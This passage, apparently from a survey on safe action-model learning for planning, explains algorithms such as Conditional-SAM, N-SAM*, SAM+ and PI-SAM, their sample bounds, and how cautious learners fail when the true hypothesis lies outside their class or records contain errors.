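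Without the single-antecedent assumption, the agent needs extra evidence mainly after someone has observed the effect. Until a patient reacts to the drug, each patient who takes it without a reaction rules out all the antecedents that held, whether these would have been separate causes or parts of a single "or". Once a reaction is on record, the assumption lets the agent dismiss every condition that was absent at the time. Without it, the agent has to rule out each of those conditions by seeing it hold in a patient who takes the drug and doesn't react.

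### Effects on objects the action does not name

SAM learns an action such as drive(truck, from, to) once for all trucks and places, but it assumes that the action affects only the objects named in its parameters. Many actions affect other objects too. In the elevator domain *Miconic*, the action stop(floor) causes every passenger on board whose destination is that floor to leave the elevator and count as served, even though passengers are not parameters of the action. This effect is *universally quantified*, meaning that it applies to every object that satisfies its antecedent.

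To learn such effects, Conditional-SAM adds placeholder objects to the ones the action names. For the stop action, having only the floor available lets it state just one of the facts used, that the elevator is at this floor. Adding a passenger as a placeholder lets it also state that the passenger is on board, is served or has this floor as a destination. This lengthens the list of candidate antecedents, which can now involve four facts instead of one. The number of possible placeholders can grow exponentially with the number of objects that each fact relates, so Mordoch and colleagues assume a known fixed limit. They say that effects with more than two placeholders are rare.

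The placeholders also let the algorithm learn more from each recorded step. When the elevator stops with eight passengers on board, the algorithm can apply its rules to each of them, which gives it eight examples of what stopping does to a passenger. But the learned precondition must also hold for every passenger. The elevator may stop only if, for each one, the literal in question is already true, none of the candidate antecedents holds, or all of them do. If even one passenger meets none of these conditions, the elevator may not stop.

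This part of the algorithm also assumes that each change matches exactly one description in terms of parameters and placeholders. If the same person were both a parameter and a passenger, the algorithm could not determine in which role the action had affected them. It further assumes that a quantified effect changes something about the quantified object. Otherwise, the condition of an effect such as "the alarm sounds if any passenger is too heavy" would be an "or" over all the passengers, which would bring back disjunctive antecedents.

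### Learners that find out by trying

Researchers had met the same exponential growth earlier, in agents that learn by experimenting. Walsh and Littman (2008), in *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions*, studied actions with preconditions but without conditional effects. They showed that an agent can't, in general, learn such actions efficiently from its own experience, but can if the preconditions are short. They also got around this restriction by giving the agent a teacher who supplies worked solutions on demand. Walsh (2010), in *Efficient learning of relational models for sequential decision making*, showed that an agent with a teacher can efficiently learn strictly more kinds of action than one that learns alone.

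A teacher helps so much with preconditions because one success rules out every condition that was absent at the time as a precondition. A success doesn't narrow down conditional effects in the same way if the agent must never be surprised. A successful treatment shows that no side effect occurred in that patient's circumstances, but not what would happen in other circumstances.

In *Autonomous Learning of Action Models for Planning*, Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern extended Walsh and Littman's work to conditional effects by letting the agent make mistakes. Their agent starts with a model that includes every rule of the form "if these variables have these values, the action gives those variables those values" that involves at most k variables. The agent assumes it can choose whichever predicted outcome suits its plan, then tries the plan. When the real outcome differs, it deletes the rules that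 predicted the wrong one. With ten yes-or-no variables, five actions and k = 2, there are about 19,000 rules. Every faulty plan removes at least one, so the agent can produce at most about that many faulty plans. The number of rules grows exponentially with k, much as the number of Conditional-SAM's candidates does with n. But the model can contain any set of rules, so it can express effects with several alternative antecedents.

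Mehta and colleagues conclude that KWIK is "too conservative a framework for model learning", because it can't handle even simple rules joined by "or". They also argue that an agent without a teacher has to err on the side of trying too much. If its model wrongly excludes an action that would have worked, the agent never tries it and so never discovers the mistake. This is a good argument when an agent can tolerate faulty plans. Mehta and colleagues suggest starting with a small k and raising it whenever the model proves inadequate. A cautious agent can't do this, because for Conditional-SAM too small an n can lead to a false prediction.

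*An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) presents *DOORmax*, an algorithm that uses KWIK but explores whatever it can't predict. The algorithm describes a state by objects and their relations. In the paper's main example, a taxi moves around a grid, and seven yes-or-no terms describe its situation. Four record whether there is a wall immediately to the north, south, east or west. The other three record whether the taxi is at the passenger's location, whether it is at the destination and whether the passenger is inside.

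Suppose the taxi drives east twice, moving one square each time. The terms are 1001001 the first time, where 1 means yes, and 1000001 the second. DOORmax compares the two strings and replaces the digit that differs with a wildcard, giving 100\*001. That digit records whether there is a wall to the west, so such a wall is irrelevant to driving east. The algorithm also compares explanations of the movement. The first move could have been "add 1 to the horizontal position" or "set it to 3", and the second could have been "add 1" or "set it to 4", so only "add 1" explains both.

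Like Conditional-SAM, DOORmax depends on strong assumptions about effects:

- For each action and each attribute of an object, such as the taxi's horizontal position, all effects are of one type, for example all additions or all assignments of a fixed value.
- Each action has at most k different effects on an attribute. No effect has two alternative conditions, no condition contains another, and no condition has more than M terms.
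- The values of an attribute before and after an action determine a unique effect of each type.

Under these assumptions, Diuk and colleagues bound the number of abstentions for each action and attribute by

h(nk + k + 1) + (h − 1),

where n is here the number of terms and h is the number of effect types. For the taxi, with seven terms, one effect and two types, that is 19. The number is small because each abstention that leads to an observed effect either introduces a new effect, eliminates a type or turns at least one digit into a wildcard, and there are only n digits for each effect.

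This bound counts only steps on which something changes. When an action changes nothing, DOORmax stores the whole string of terms and predicts "no change" only if that exact string recurs. Seven terms allow up to 128 such strings, and each added term doubles the number. Diuk and colleagues say that in the worst case the agent sees exponentially many of these failures before it sees the effects it needs to learn. A related algorithm guarantees a bound of order nᴹ even in that case, but the exponent is again the length of the condition. DOORmax and Conditional-SAM can therefore learn quickly from an effect they observe, but need far more data to become certain that nothing will happen.

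DOORmax responds to this uncertainty as R-max does, by trying the action. In experiments on a grid of 25 squares, it took 529 steps to learn the best policy for a set of test problems, compared with 1,676 for a version of R-max that did not use objects. On a grid of 100 squares, it took 821 steps, compared with 19,866. DOORmax scaled better because it learns once what a wall does and applies this to every wall. It also learned to cross the first screen of the video game *Pitfall* in 494 actions, and could then cross it in 94. *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Marom and Rosman, 2018) later extended the approach to more tasks while keeping provable bounds.

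An agent that can tolerate surprises can learn conditional effects from few of them. Suppose again that there are ten facts and five actions, and that each effect has a single antecedent of any length. For each action and literal, the agent can guess like the learner for the machine with twenty switches, predicting "no" whenever it is uncertain. It then meets at most eleven surprises per action and literal, or at most 1,100 in total for five actions and twenty literals. Conditional-SAM's bound for antecedents of up to three literals was 4.1 million trajectories. The agent that Jewett and colleagues built is similarly optimistic about antecedents. It starts with the simplest ones and adds a literal only when the data contradict them, so after many ordinary flu patients it would expect the first patient with the rare blood type to have no reaction either.

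## Certainty about quantities, chances and unobserved facts

Conditional-SAM and the earlier planners learn from records that list every relevant yes-or-no fact, in worlds where the same action in the same state always has the same result. A real robot also has to deal with quantities such as battery charge, with actions that sometimes fail by chance, and with sensors that miss things.

### Quantities

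Suppose a delivery robot can climb a ramp if its load in kilograms is no more than its battery charge, which runs from 1 to 5. The robot doesn't know this rule. It has recorded three successful climbs, one at charge 1 with no load, one at charge 4 with no load, and one at charge 4 with 3 kg.

*Learning Safe Numeric Action Models* (Mordoch, Juba and Stern, 2023) introduced the algorithm N-SAM ("numeric SAM") for such cases. It assumes that preconditions are conjunctions of linear inequalities, such as "load minus charge is at most 0". The states that satisfy these preconditions form a convex set, so if an action works in two states, it also works in every state on the straight line between them. N-SAM permits an action only inside the *convex hull* of the states where it has worked, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. On a chart of charge against load, the hull is the area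 inside a rubber band stretched around the recorded points.

| Load | Charge 1 | Charge 2 | Charge 3 | Charge 4 | Charge 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | impossible | impossible | impossible | refused | refused |
| 3 kg | impossible | impossible | refused | recorded | refused |
| 2 kg | impossible | refused | permitted | permitted | refused |
| 1 kg | refused | permitted | permitted | permitted | refused |
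| 0 kg | recorded | permitted | permitted | recorded | refused |

The climb would work for 19 of these combinations, and N-SAM permits 10. It rules out every climb at charge 5, because the records only go up to 4 and could fit an upper limit on charge.

N-SAM learns effects by linear regression. It assumes that the charge after a climb is w₀ + w₁ · charge + w₂ · load and solves for the three coefficients. If the recorded climbs left charges of 0.5, 3.5 and 2.9, the only solution is charge − 0.5 − 0.2 · load.

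With |X| quantities there are |X| + 1 coefficients, so N-SAM needs |X| + 1 *affinely independent* records of each action. For two quantities, this means three points that do not lie on one line. With fewer records, many formulas fit the effects and the hull is flat, which standard hull software can't handle. N-SAM then forbids the action everywhere, even in states where it has already worked. The requirement grows quickly if effects can involve squares and products. Nine quantities then produce 54 terms, so each action needs 55 affinely independent records.

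*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* removes this requirement with an improved algorithm, N-SAM\*. It finds the directions in which the records vary, computes the hull in those directions only, and allows no deviation from the records in any other direction. Suppose the robot has records of only the two climbs without a load. N-SAM\* then permits a climb at any charge from 1 to 4, provided the load is zero. The records don't show how a load affects the battery, so infinitely many formulas fit them, but all of these formulas give the same result when the load is zero. With a single record, N-SAM\* permits the action only at the recorded values.

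No learner with the same assumptions can safely permit an action in a state outside the hull. For any such state, some inequality holds for all the recorded successes but not for that state, and that inequality could be a real precondition. This is the same unanimity rule, applied to infinitely many hypotheses.

### Why failed attempts do not help

N-SAM\* ignores failed attempts. In their 2026 paper on online learning, Mordoch and colleagues prove that, if an action's preconditions are conjunctions of linear inequalities, learning from failures would not enlarge the set of states in which a learner can safely permit the action. The largest such set is the convex hull of the states in which the action has succeeded.

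For example, the state with charge 5 and no load is excluded by the inequality "charge is at most 4", which holds for every recorded success. Every recorded failure also lies outside the hull of the successes, so further inequalities can exclude each failure without excluding any success. Together, these inequalities form a precondition that fits all the records and rules out a climb at charge 5, so a safe learner has to allow for the possibility that it is the true one.

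The proof relies on the number of inequalities being unlimited. Suppose the designer knew that climbing depended on a single charge threshold. A success at charge 3 and a failure at charge 1 would then show that the threshold is a minimum, and the robot could safely climb at charge 5. If there can be two thresholds, the same results show that there is a minimum but don't rule out a maximum.

Failures are still useful to an agent that explores, such as NOAM. A cautious agent gains new permissions only when someone else demonstrates a success outside the hull.

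### How many records a hull needs

*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* uses older results to show that no finite number of records lets a safe learner guarantee high coverage for every distribution of demonstrations, even if the precondition is a single inequality such as x ≤ y. Suppose all the demonstrated climbs lie on a curved arc in the chart of charge against load. Each new point falls outside the hull of the earlier ones, so the robot would have refused each new climb before seeing it demonstrated.

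Even less awkward data can require many records. If the recorded states are spread evenly through a ball, the number of records needed grows exponentially with the number of quantities, as it did for the linear classifiers that Hopkins and colleagues studied.

Preconditions that limit one quantity at a time are much easier to learn. They form a box, and the smallest box around the successes is safe. With ten quantities, about 2,400 recorded uses of an action give 95 percent confidence that the box covers at least 95 percent of future uses. Kivinen's learner needed unlimited data for rectangles because it also had to be certain of every "no". But the smallest box is safe only if the designer is right that the true preconditions form a box. On the ramp they don't, and the smallest box around the three climbs includes charge 1 with 3 kg, where the robot can't climb.

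### Numeric benchmarks

*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* reports tests on ten benchmark domains, with 80 training problems and 20 test problems in each. The comparison was with PlanMiner, an algorithm that learns numeric models without a safety guarantee. Here are the results for six of the domains, after the largest amounts of training data:

| Domain | Share of possible steps that N-SAM\* permits | Share of test problems where PlanMiner's model gave an unworkable plan |
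|---|---|---|
| Counters | 64% | 31% |
| Farmland | 35% | 75% |
| Rovers | 44% | 36% |
| Sailing | 31% | 100% |
| Satellite | 13% | 1% |
| Zenotravel | 65% | 1% |

The last column is an average over different amounts of training data. N-SAM and N-SAM\* never produced an unworkable plan. PlanMiner's low figure for Zenotravel, an air travel domain, does not indicate success, because planners using its model found 95 to 100 percent of the test problems unsolvable. PlanMiner had learned, for example, that refueling adds the tank's full capacity to the fuel already in it.

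The shares in the middle column look low partly because many test steps were random actions that no sensible plan would include. With only a few training trajectories, N-SAM\* solved 75 percent of the Zenotravel problems, while N-SAM did not yet have enough independent records to solve any. Caution still limited both safe algorithms, which mostly solved fewer problems than PlanMiner in Rovers, in a warehouse domain and in two versions of a delivery domain.

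Zenotravel and one of the delivery domains involve quantities multiplied together. For these two domains, the experimenters gave the safe algorithms the terms each action used, because the hull software could handle at most eight dimensions.

Computers also round numbers, so even a correct formula can give a slightly wrong prediction. Mordoch and colleagues allowed for this in 2023 by letting each step be off by up to ε and bounding the error of a whole plan by ε times its length. This bound holds only if actions don't magnify earlier errors, as happens, for example, when an action doubles a quantity and so doubles its error. If every recorded state is inside the true limits by more than the total error, the plans still work, but they can't guarantee a goal that requires an exact value. In the Zenotravel tests, going from four decimal places to eight made no noticeable difference.

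### Chance

If an action's effects are random, no number of records can rule out a side effect. A thousand patients may take a drug without a reaction even if it harms one person in a million. Juba and Stern's algorithm, SAM+, therefore learns a range for the probability of each effect. It learns preconditions as SAM does, so it still never permits an action the agent can't take.

For an action a and a literal ℓ, let n be the number of recorded uses of a in which ℓ was false beforehand, and k the number of those in which ℓ was true afterwards. The range for the probability that a makes ℓ true is:

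- from 0 to ln(1/δ′)/n, if k = 0;
- k/n ± √( ln(2/δ′) / 2n ), if k is between 0 and n;
- from 1 − ln(1/δ′)/n to 1, if k = n.

If n = 0, the range is 0 to 1. With δ′ = δ/(2|F||A|), where |F| is the number of facts and |A| the number of actions, all the ranges contain the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ.

With ten facts, five actions and δ = 0.05, the probability of a reaction is at most 0.76 percent if none of 1,000 patients reacted, and between about 3.6 and 16.4 percent if 100 did. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take 7.6 million patients without a reaction. The planner then looks for the policy with the highest chance of reaching the goal under the least favorable probabilities within the ranges.

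SAM+ assumes that each effect occurs independently of the others. Suppose a robot arm has a 10 percent chance of knocking a vase off a table, and the vase breaks whenever it falls. "On the floor" and "broken" each have a probability of 10 percent. A model with independent effects gives only a 1 percent chance of both, and a 9 percent chance that the vase breaks without falling. But without an assumption like this, the learner would have to estimate a separate probability for every combination of state, action and next state. With ten facts and five actions, that is about 5.2 million probabilities.

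The basic version of SAM+ also excludes conditional effects. If only patients with a rare blood type react to a drug, SAM+ treats the reactions as chance events that could happen to any patient, so it greatly underestimates the risk for the next patient with that type. Juba and Stern say that SAM+ can be extended to effects that depend on a small, fixed number of facts.

Their completeness guarantee compares the planner with the demonstrators. Suppose the demonstrators reach their goals with probability p and take L steps on average. If the number of trajectories m satisfies

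m ≥ ( 4096 · |A|²|F|³L² / ((1 − ε)⁴ε⁴) ) · ln(4|F||A|/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the planner reaches its goals with probability at least p − ε, on average over new problems. The demonstrators do not have to succeed every time, but the guarantee is only as good as their success rate.

The bound is polynomial, but for ten facts, five actions, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 it is about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ trajectories. With deterministic actions, about 580 were enough for a problem of the same size. Much of the difference comes from errors that build up over a plan. Each estimate has to be accurate to within roughly ε/(|F|L), and the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. The proof also requires this accuracy for actions and situations that rarely appear in the demonstrations. A sharper analysis might lower the bound considerably.

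Most existing planners take a single probability for each effect. For these planners, SAM+ uses the midpoint of each range and forbids any action that has too wide a range. This weakens the guarantee, because a plan's chance of success in the model may be up to 1 + ε times its true chance.

Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, replace independence with the assumption that each action has only a few possible outcomes. A single outcome can change any number of facts at once. In the vase example, one outcome changes nothing and the other leaves the vase both broken and on the floor. They say that many benchmark domains fit this description. However, a record may not show which outcome occurred. If the vase was already lying broken on the floor, both outcomes produce the same state.

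The algorithm permits an action only in states where its model of the probabilities is accurate. If the demonstrations achieve goals of a certain kind, the learned model will, with high probability, also contain plans for such goals. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and uses polynomially many trajectories as long as the number of outcomes per action stays below a fixed constant.

### Facts missing from the records

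Records can also have gaps. If a fact is always missing, a safe model cannot permit any action, but PI-SAM ("partial information SAM"), an algorithm by Le and colleagues, can learn from records in which facts are missing only some of the time. It assumes that actions are deterministic and that the recorded facts are correct.

PI-SAM applies SAM's rules to a fact only if the record shows its value both before and after the action. Suppose a truck drove off while the package was visibly not at B, and the record doesn't show where the package was afterwards. "Package at B" can't be a precondition for driving, but PI-SAM still keeps it as one because the drive might have moved the package to B. Dropping the precondition would let the truck drive when the package is elsewhere, and the model would predict without evidence that the package stays there.

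The guarantee requires a limit on how much is missing. Whenever an agent takes an action while a literal that is not one of its preconditions is false, the record must show the corresponding fact both before and after with probability at least η. PI-SAM's model then fails to solve at most a fraction ε of new problems, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (1/(εη)) · ( 2 ln 3 · |A||F| + ln(1/δ) ).

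For ten facts, five actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,100 trajectories when every fact is visible. If a sensor detects each fact half the time, η is one quarter and the number rises to about 4,500. If it detects each fact a tenth of the time, η is 0.01 and the number is about 113,000.

Experiments matched this pattern. In the puzzle game Sokoban, SAM needed 6 recorded steps to learn the exact preconditions when every fact was visible. PI-SAM needed 55 when each fact had a 30 percent chance of being visible, and 563 when the chance was 10 percent. Le and colleagues compared PI-SAM with FAMA, which has no safety guarantee. In a transport domain with 30 percent visibility, FAMA's preconditions allowed 80 percent of the valid steps, but 23 percent of the steps they allowed were invalid. PI-SAM's preconditions allowed 83 percent of the valid steps and no invalid ones.

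The companion algorithm, EPI-SAM ("extended PI-SAM"), also uses evidence that spans several steps. Suppose a robot presses a switch and then turns a key. The record shows that a lamp was off at the start and on at the end, but its state in between is missing. At least one action must have turned the lamp on. If other records show that the robot can turn the key whether the lamp is on or off, it can light the lamp by doing both, even though it can't predict the lamp's state after the first step.

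EPI-SAM writes all such clues as logical formulas and passes them to a *conformant* planner, which looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal however the gaps are filled in. Le and colleagues prove that no other safe model built from the same records can solve more problems.

### Several agents acting at once

The same ambiguity arises when agents act simultaneously. Suppose one robot pushes a door while another presses a button, and the door opens. Either action could have opened it, or both could have been necessary. A record of one robot acting alone might settle this, but more records of both acting together will not.

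Mordoch, Karat and colleagues present two algorithms for such records in *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations*. MA-SAM ("multi-agent SAM") learns a separate model of each agent's actions. The paper proves a lower bound on the number of observations a safe learner needs, and shows that under some conditions MA-SAM may need an unlimited number. MA-SAM+ also learns *macro-actions*, which combine several agents' simultaneous actions into one. It can therefore let the robots push and press together even if it hasn't learned what either action does alone.

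Mordoch and colleagues tested both algorithms on domains from a multi-agent planning competition and on a new domain based on the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*. Both algorithms solved significantly more problems than methods based on single-agent SAM. They performed similarly in many settings, but MA-SAM+ did far better in some domains.

### What is left of certainty

The agent can still predict the result of a permitted plan exactly, apart from rounding, when it deals with quantities, missing facts and simultaneous actions. This requires permitting fewer actions, or permitting some only in combination.

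When actions have random effects, the agent can still be certain that it can take a permitted action, but it can predict the outcome only as a probability, and its range for that probability may be wrong. With deterministic actions, δ covered only the chance of missing plans, but in SAM+ it also covers the chance that the records misrepresent the risk of harm. If they do, the planner will repeat the error in every plan that relies on them.

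## When the true world is not among the hypotheses

SAM+ can underestimate a risk because its records happened to be unrepresentative. It and all the other learners so far can also fail because the designer gave them the wrong hypothesis class. This is the main objection to agents that act only when they are certain, and it rests on two premises:

1. *Agreement among the surviving hypotheses proves something only if the truth is one of them.* The safety proofs rely on the fact that correct observations never eliminate the true hypothesis. If the class never contained it, the survivors may agree with each other and not with the world.
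2. *People choose the class, and they will often make it too small.* They have to choose before the data arrive, and a larger class needs more data. With Conditional-SAM, for example, a low limit on the length of antecedents greatly reduces the number of trajectories required.

If both premises hold, an agent can be unanimous and wrong, and it will act just as readily as when it is right.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) give the clearest statement of this objection in the AI alignment literature, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They retell an old parable about an army that trained a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network learned to recognize brightness instead, because all the Soviet tanks in its training pictures stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A KWIK learner that considered both "tank type" and "brightness"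 would abstain on a bright picture of an American tank. But the KWIK model makes what they call "a strong realizability assumption", which is that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. If "tank type" were not among them, the learner would label the American tank Soviet instead of abstaining.

The first premise is slightly stronger than safety requires. An agent that follows the unanimity rule makes a mistake on an input only if every surviving hypothesis is wrong about that input. If one is right and the others are wrong, they disagree and the agent abstains. So the class doesn't have to contain a perfect description of the world, as long as at least one surviving hypothesis is right about each input.

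There is little evidence on the second premise. Mordoch and colleagues tested Conditional-SAM on six domains that met all of its assumptions. They excluded domains that didn't, such as those where an effect depends on whether two parameters are the same object. This is a reasonable way to test whether an algorithm behaves as its theorem says it should, but it can't show how often a designer's assumptions will be wrong.

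### Four patients and a missing hypothesis

Suppose the flu medicine causes an allergic reaction only in patients who have the rare blood type *and* are short of sleep. The designer assumes that no antecedent has more than one literal, so n = 1. To keep the example small, the records cover just three facts: blood type, sleep and whether the patient is having a reaction. They contain four patients, and the drug changed none of these facts in any of them:

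| Patient | Blood type | Sleep | Reaction, before and after | Causes of a reaction that this record rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary | rested | no | "true", ordinary blood, rested, no reaction |
| 2 | rare | rested | no | rare blood |
| 3 | ordinary | short of sleep | no | short of sleep |
| 4 | rare | short of sleep | yes | none |

The first three patients rule out every single-literal cause of a new reaction. Conditional-SAM would still not allow treating a tired patient with the rare type, but for a reason unrelated to the reaction. It has no data on giving the drug to such a patient, so it can't rule out that the drug changes the blood type of tired people or cures the tiredness of people with the rare type. The fourth patient rules out both effects, because that patient's blood type and tiredness stayed the same.

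A fifth patient has the rare blood type, is short of sleep and is not having a reaction. The learned model permits the drug and predicts that nothing will change, but the patient has a reaction. With n = 2, the algorithm would not have permitted the drug. It would still have listed "rare blood and short of sleep" as a possible cause, because the only recorded patient who met both conditions was already having a reaction.

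The data contained no sign that the learned model was wrong. The model fits all four records exactly, and the records would have been the same if the drug were harmless to everyone. Records from ten thousand more patients of the same four kinds would not have revealed the error. If the designer had set aside half of those records to test the model, it would have scored 100 percent.

### An alarm that comes after the mistake

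One reply is that the agent can find out that its class is wrong. Aineto and Scala's VSLAM algorithm checks for an empty version space, which they call a *collapse*. If an agent acts only when all the surviving hypotheses predict the same outcome, a single unexpected outcome eliminates them all. An agent that observes every outcome and stops at the first surprise therefore makes at most one wrong prediction before someone has to reconsider the class. That limit is valuable if the first mistake is survivable, but it doesn't protect the fifth patient from that mistake.

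Sometimes the problem shows up before anyone acts on the learned model. VSLAM assumes that effects are unconditional. Suppose its records contain two patients who took the drug, and only one developed a reaction. The first patient's record implies that the reaction is an effect of the drug, but the other's rules that out. No model in the class fits both records, so the version space collapses. The two patients who misled Stern and Juba's planner would not cause this collapse, since neither of them developed a new reaction.

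Conditional-SAM, as published, has no such alarm. Once the fifth patient's reaction is in the records, the algorithm's list of possible causes for a reaction is empty. The pseudocode skips every literal with an empty list. This is harmless for an effect that the action has never produced, since the empty list then means that nothing triggers the effect, but the pseudocode also skips effects that the action has produced. The rebuilt model therefore again permits the drug for a tired patient with the rare type and again predicts no reaction, even though the records contain a counterexample. A one-line check would fix this by reporting an error whenever a recorded effect has no possible cause left.

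### What a larger class can and cannot fix

The designer could also have started with n = 2. In the earlier example with ten facts and five actions, this raises the bound on the number of trajectories about thirteenfold, and a learner that considers only pairs of conditions can still miss an effect that depends on three. This gap closes only when n equals the number of facts. The learner can then rule out an effect it has never seen only in states that the records contain, so it has almost stopped generalizing. Even then, it can't account for a cause that nobody recorded.

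*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a reason to think that no hypothesis class can contain everything. A real agent is part of its environment, so its models have to fit inside the world they describe. Traditional theories instead treat the agent as separate from its environment and able to model it in every detail.

This argument is less damaging to a cautious planner than it may seem, because a model of a washing machine only has to be right about the few facts it mentions, not describe the whole world. But the argument does mean that a designer can't make the class of hypotheses safe just by adding more until nothing is missing, and needs to know something about washing machines to have confidence in the class.

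### Tolerating a limited misfit

Another reply is to assume that the class is only slightly wrong. Zhang and Chaudhuri study the case where the truth differs from some hypothesis in the class on at most l inputs. They prove that if the learner may make fewer than l mistakes, an adversary can force it to abstain forever, even if the class has only one member. Suppose the single hypothesis is "the drug is safe for everyone", and it is false for just one of an unlimited number of patient types. A learner that may make no mistakes has to abstain on each new type until it finds the exception, and the adversary can keep it abstaining by never presenting that type. Learners that randomize their answers face the same problem.

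If the learner may make k mistakes and k is at least l, its mistakes and abstentions together number at most

e(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k + 1 − l)),

where e ≈ 2.718. For 10,000 hypotheses, a single possible exception makes a large difference to the guarantees:

| Mistakes permitted | Mistakes plus abstentions, truth in the class | Mistakes plus abstentions, one exception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 | no finite bound in general |
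| 1 | 140 | about 54,000 |
| 2 | 39 | about 820 |
| 3 | 22 | about 230 |

The two columns come from different formulas, and the second is probably looser. The first row is the one that matters for an agent that must never be wrong, because one possible exception in an unlimited world removes the guarantee that the agent will be useful.

*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) allows for hypotheses that are slightly wrong everywhere. In its agnostic version of KWIK, the hypothesis class only has to contain a function close to the true one, and the learner's predictions may be off by a margin that depends on how close that function is.

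A variant of enumeration shows how this can work when observations are exact. Suppose the best hypothesis differs from the truth by at most D on any input, and the learner knows D. The learner keeps every hypothesis whose predictions have all been within D of the observed outputs. If the remaining hypotheses' predictions for a new input span no more than 2D, it answers with the midpoint of that range. Otherwise, it abstains.

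Suppose three formulas predict how much charge a robot will use on a trip, and the best formula is always within D = 0.5 units of the truth. If they predict 2, 2.4 and 2.8 units, the learner answers 2.4. The best formula's prediction is at most 0.4 from this answer and at most 0.5 from the truth, so the error is at most 0.9. If they predict 2, 2.4 and 3.5, the learner abstains and observes the real figure. That figure can't be within 0.5 of both 2 and 3.5, so the learner can rule out at least one formula. The learner still abstains at most |H| − 1 times, but its answers can now be off by as much as 2D.

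Szita and Szepesvári's main positive result is that agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to collect reward, as R-max does, are still efficient if their learner is efficient in the agnostic sense. They also show that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard model, even for simple problems. Taylor and colleagues consider this a severe limitation and point out that for linear functions, the number of questions to the user may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, whereas a standard KWIK learner with exact observations abstains at most once per dimension.

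The difficulty arises partly because errors add up. In the network of routes, the learner calculated one edge's cost by subtracting a second edge's cost from a third's. If each of the three costs can differ from the best linear formula by 0.5, the result can be off by 1.5. Longer calculations can magnify the errors further, so the learner can't extend its knowledge to new inputs as freely as before.

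Agnostic KWIK also offers little help with yes-or-no effects. If 1 stands for a reaction and 0 for none, a hypothesis that wrongly predicts "no reaction" for the fifth patient is off by 1. A learner that tolerates errors of that size can make any prediction.

### One wrong record

Even when the class contains the true hypothesis, a recording error can make the learner eliminate it. Suppose the learner starts with the four original hypotheses about the flu drug, and the drug really causes a reaction only in people with the rare blood type. After one ordinary patient, "nobody" and "only the rare type" are left. Then a clerk records another ordinary patient as having the rare type. That patient has no reaction, so the learner eliminates the true hypothesis. The version space hasn't collapsed, because "nobody" is still left. The error has made the learner certain that the drug harms nobody, so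 it will give the drug to the next patient who really has the rare type.

More data makes this worse. If the clerk misrecords one ordinary patient in a thousand in this way, 10,000 ordinary patients will produce about ten such errors, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. A learner that has read enough imperfect records is almost sure to have deleted the true hypothesis. In *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) describe version spaces as brittle because "a single mishap" may permanently eliminate the best hypothesis.

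If at most c records can be wrong, the learner can wait until c + 1 records contradict a hypothesis before eliminating it. The true hypothesis then always survives, so any answer the remaining hypotheses agree on is correct. In the KWIK model with yes-or-no outputs, this raises the limit on abstentions from |H| − 1 to (c + 1)|H| − 1, which is 29,999 for 10,000 hypotheses and two possible errors. But the designer has to know c, and if errors arrive at a steady rate, c has to grow with the data.

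Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a learner that never eliminates a hypothesis and chooses which cases to ask about. For each new case, it finds the hypothesis with the lowest error rate so far and the best one that gives the opposite answer. It asks for the true answer if their error rates are close, and asks with only a small probability if they are far apart. That probability never reaches zero, so later evidence can still outweigh an early mistake.

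For the 10,000 patients, ten of whom have misrecorded blood types, the hypothesis "nobody" has no errors and "only the rare type" has ten, a gap of 0.1 percentage points. After that many cases, the algorithm treats any gap below about 4 points as too small to choose between hypotheses, so it would ask about the next patient with the rare type, whereas the strict learner would have been certain and wrong.

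Softer elimination gives up the guarantee for individual cases. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the hypothesis their learner finally picks has an error rate close to the lowest in the class. Here the learner would pick "nobody", which fits the records best, and its mistakes on one patient in two thousand hardly affect the average. The learner also keeps asking questions, and in the worst case their number has to grow in proportion to the number of cases, at a rate that depends on how often the best hypothesis is wrong.

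Planning agents face a similar trade-off. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that an agent can find a nearly optimal policy even if the real system is outside its class of models, as long as some model in the class has low training error and the agent has a good range of exploratory data. Neither condition guarantees that any particular action will have the predicted result.

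### Noticing that something is missing

Taylor and colleagues want a learner that detects when the world contains patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well, and then flags its predictions as doubtful. They also suggest replacing the separate hypotheses with one joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. Useful guarantees might then be possible if the distribution contains "a grain of truth", meaning it is a mixture that includes at least one good distribution. This condition is a weaker form of realizability. They leave open how to compute with such a distribution.

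A learner that flags poor fits would be an improvement wherever the misfit shows in the data. It would have caught the conflicting records that made VSLAM's version space collapse, and perhaps subtler signs, such as a formula that always slightly underestimates battery use. It would not have helped in the example of the four patients, because the hypothesis "the drug changes nothing" fitted perfectly until the fifth patient took the drug.

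The learner would have hesitated in time only if it had treated the new combination of rare blood, lack of sleep and no current reaction as a reason for doubt, even though it had seen each of those facts before. Setting n = 2 makes it do this for pairs of facts. But every new patient combines *some* facts in a new way, and the learner's records don't show which combinations matter, so somebody has to decide that beforehand.

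## Acting on high probability instead of certainty

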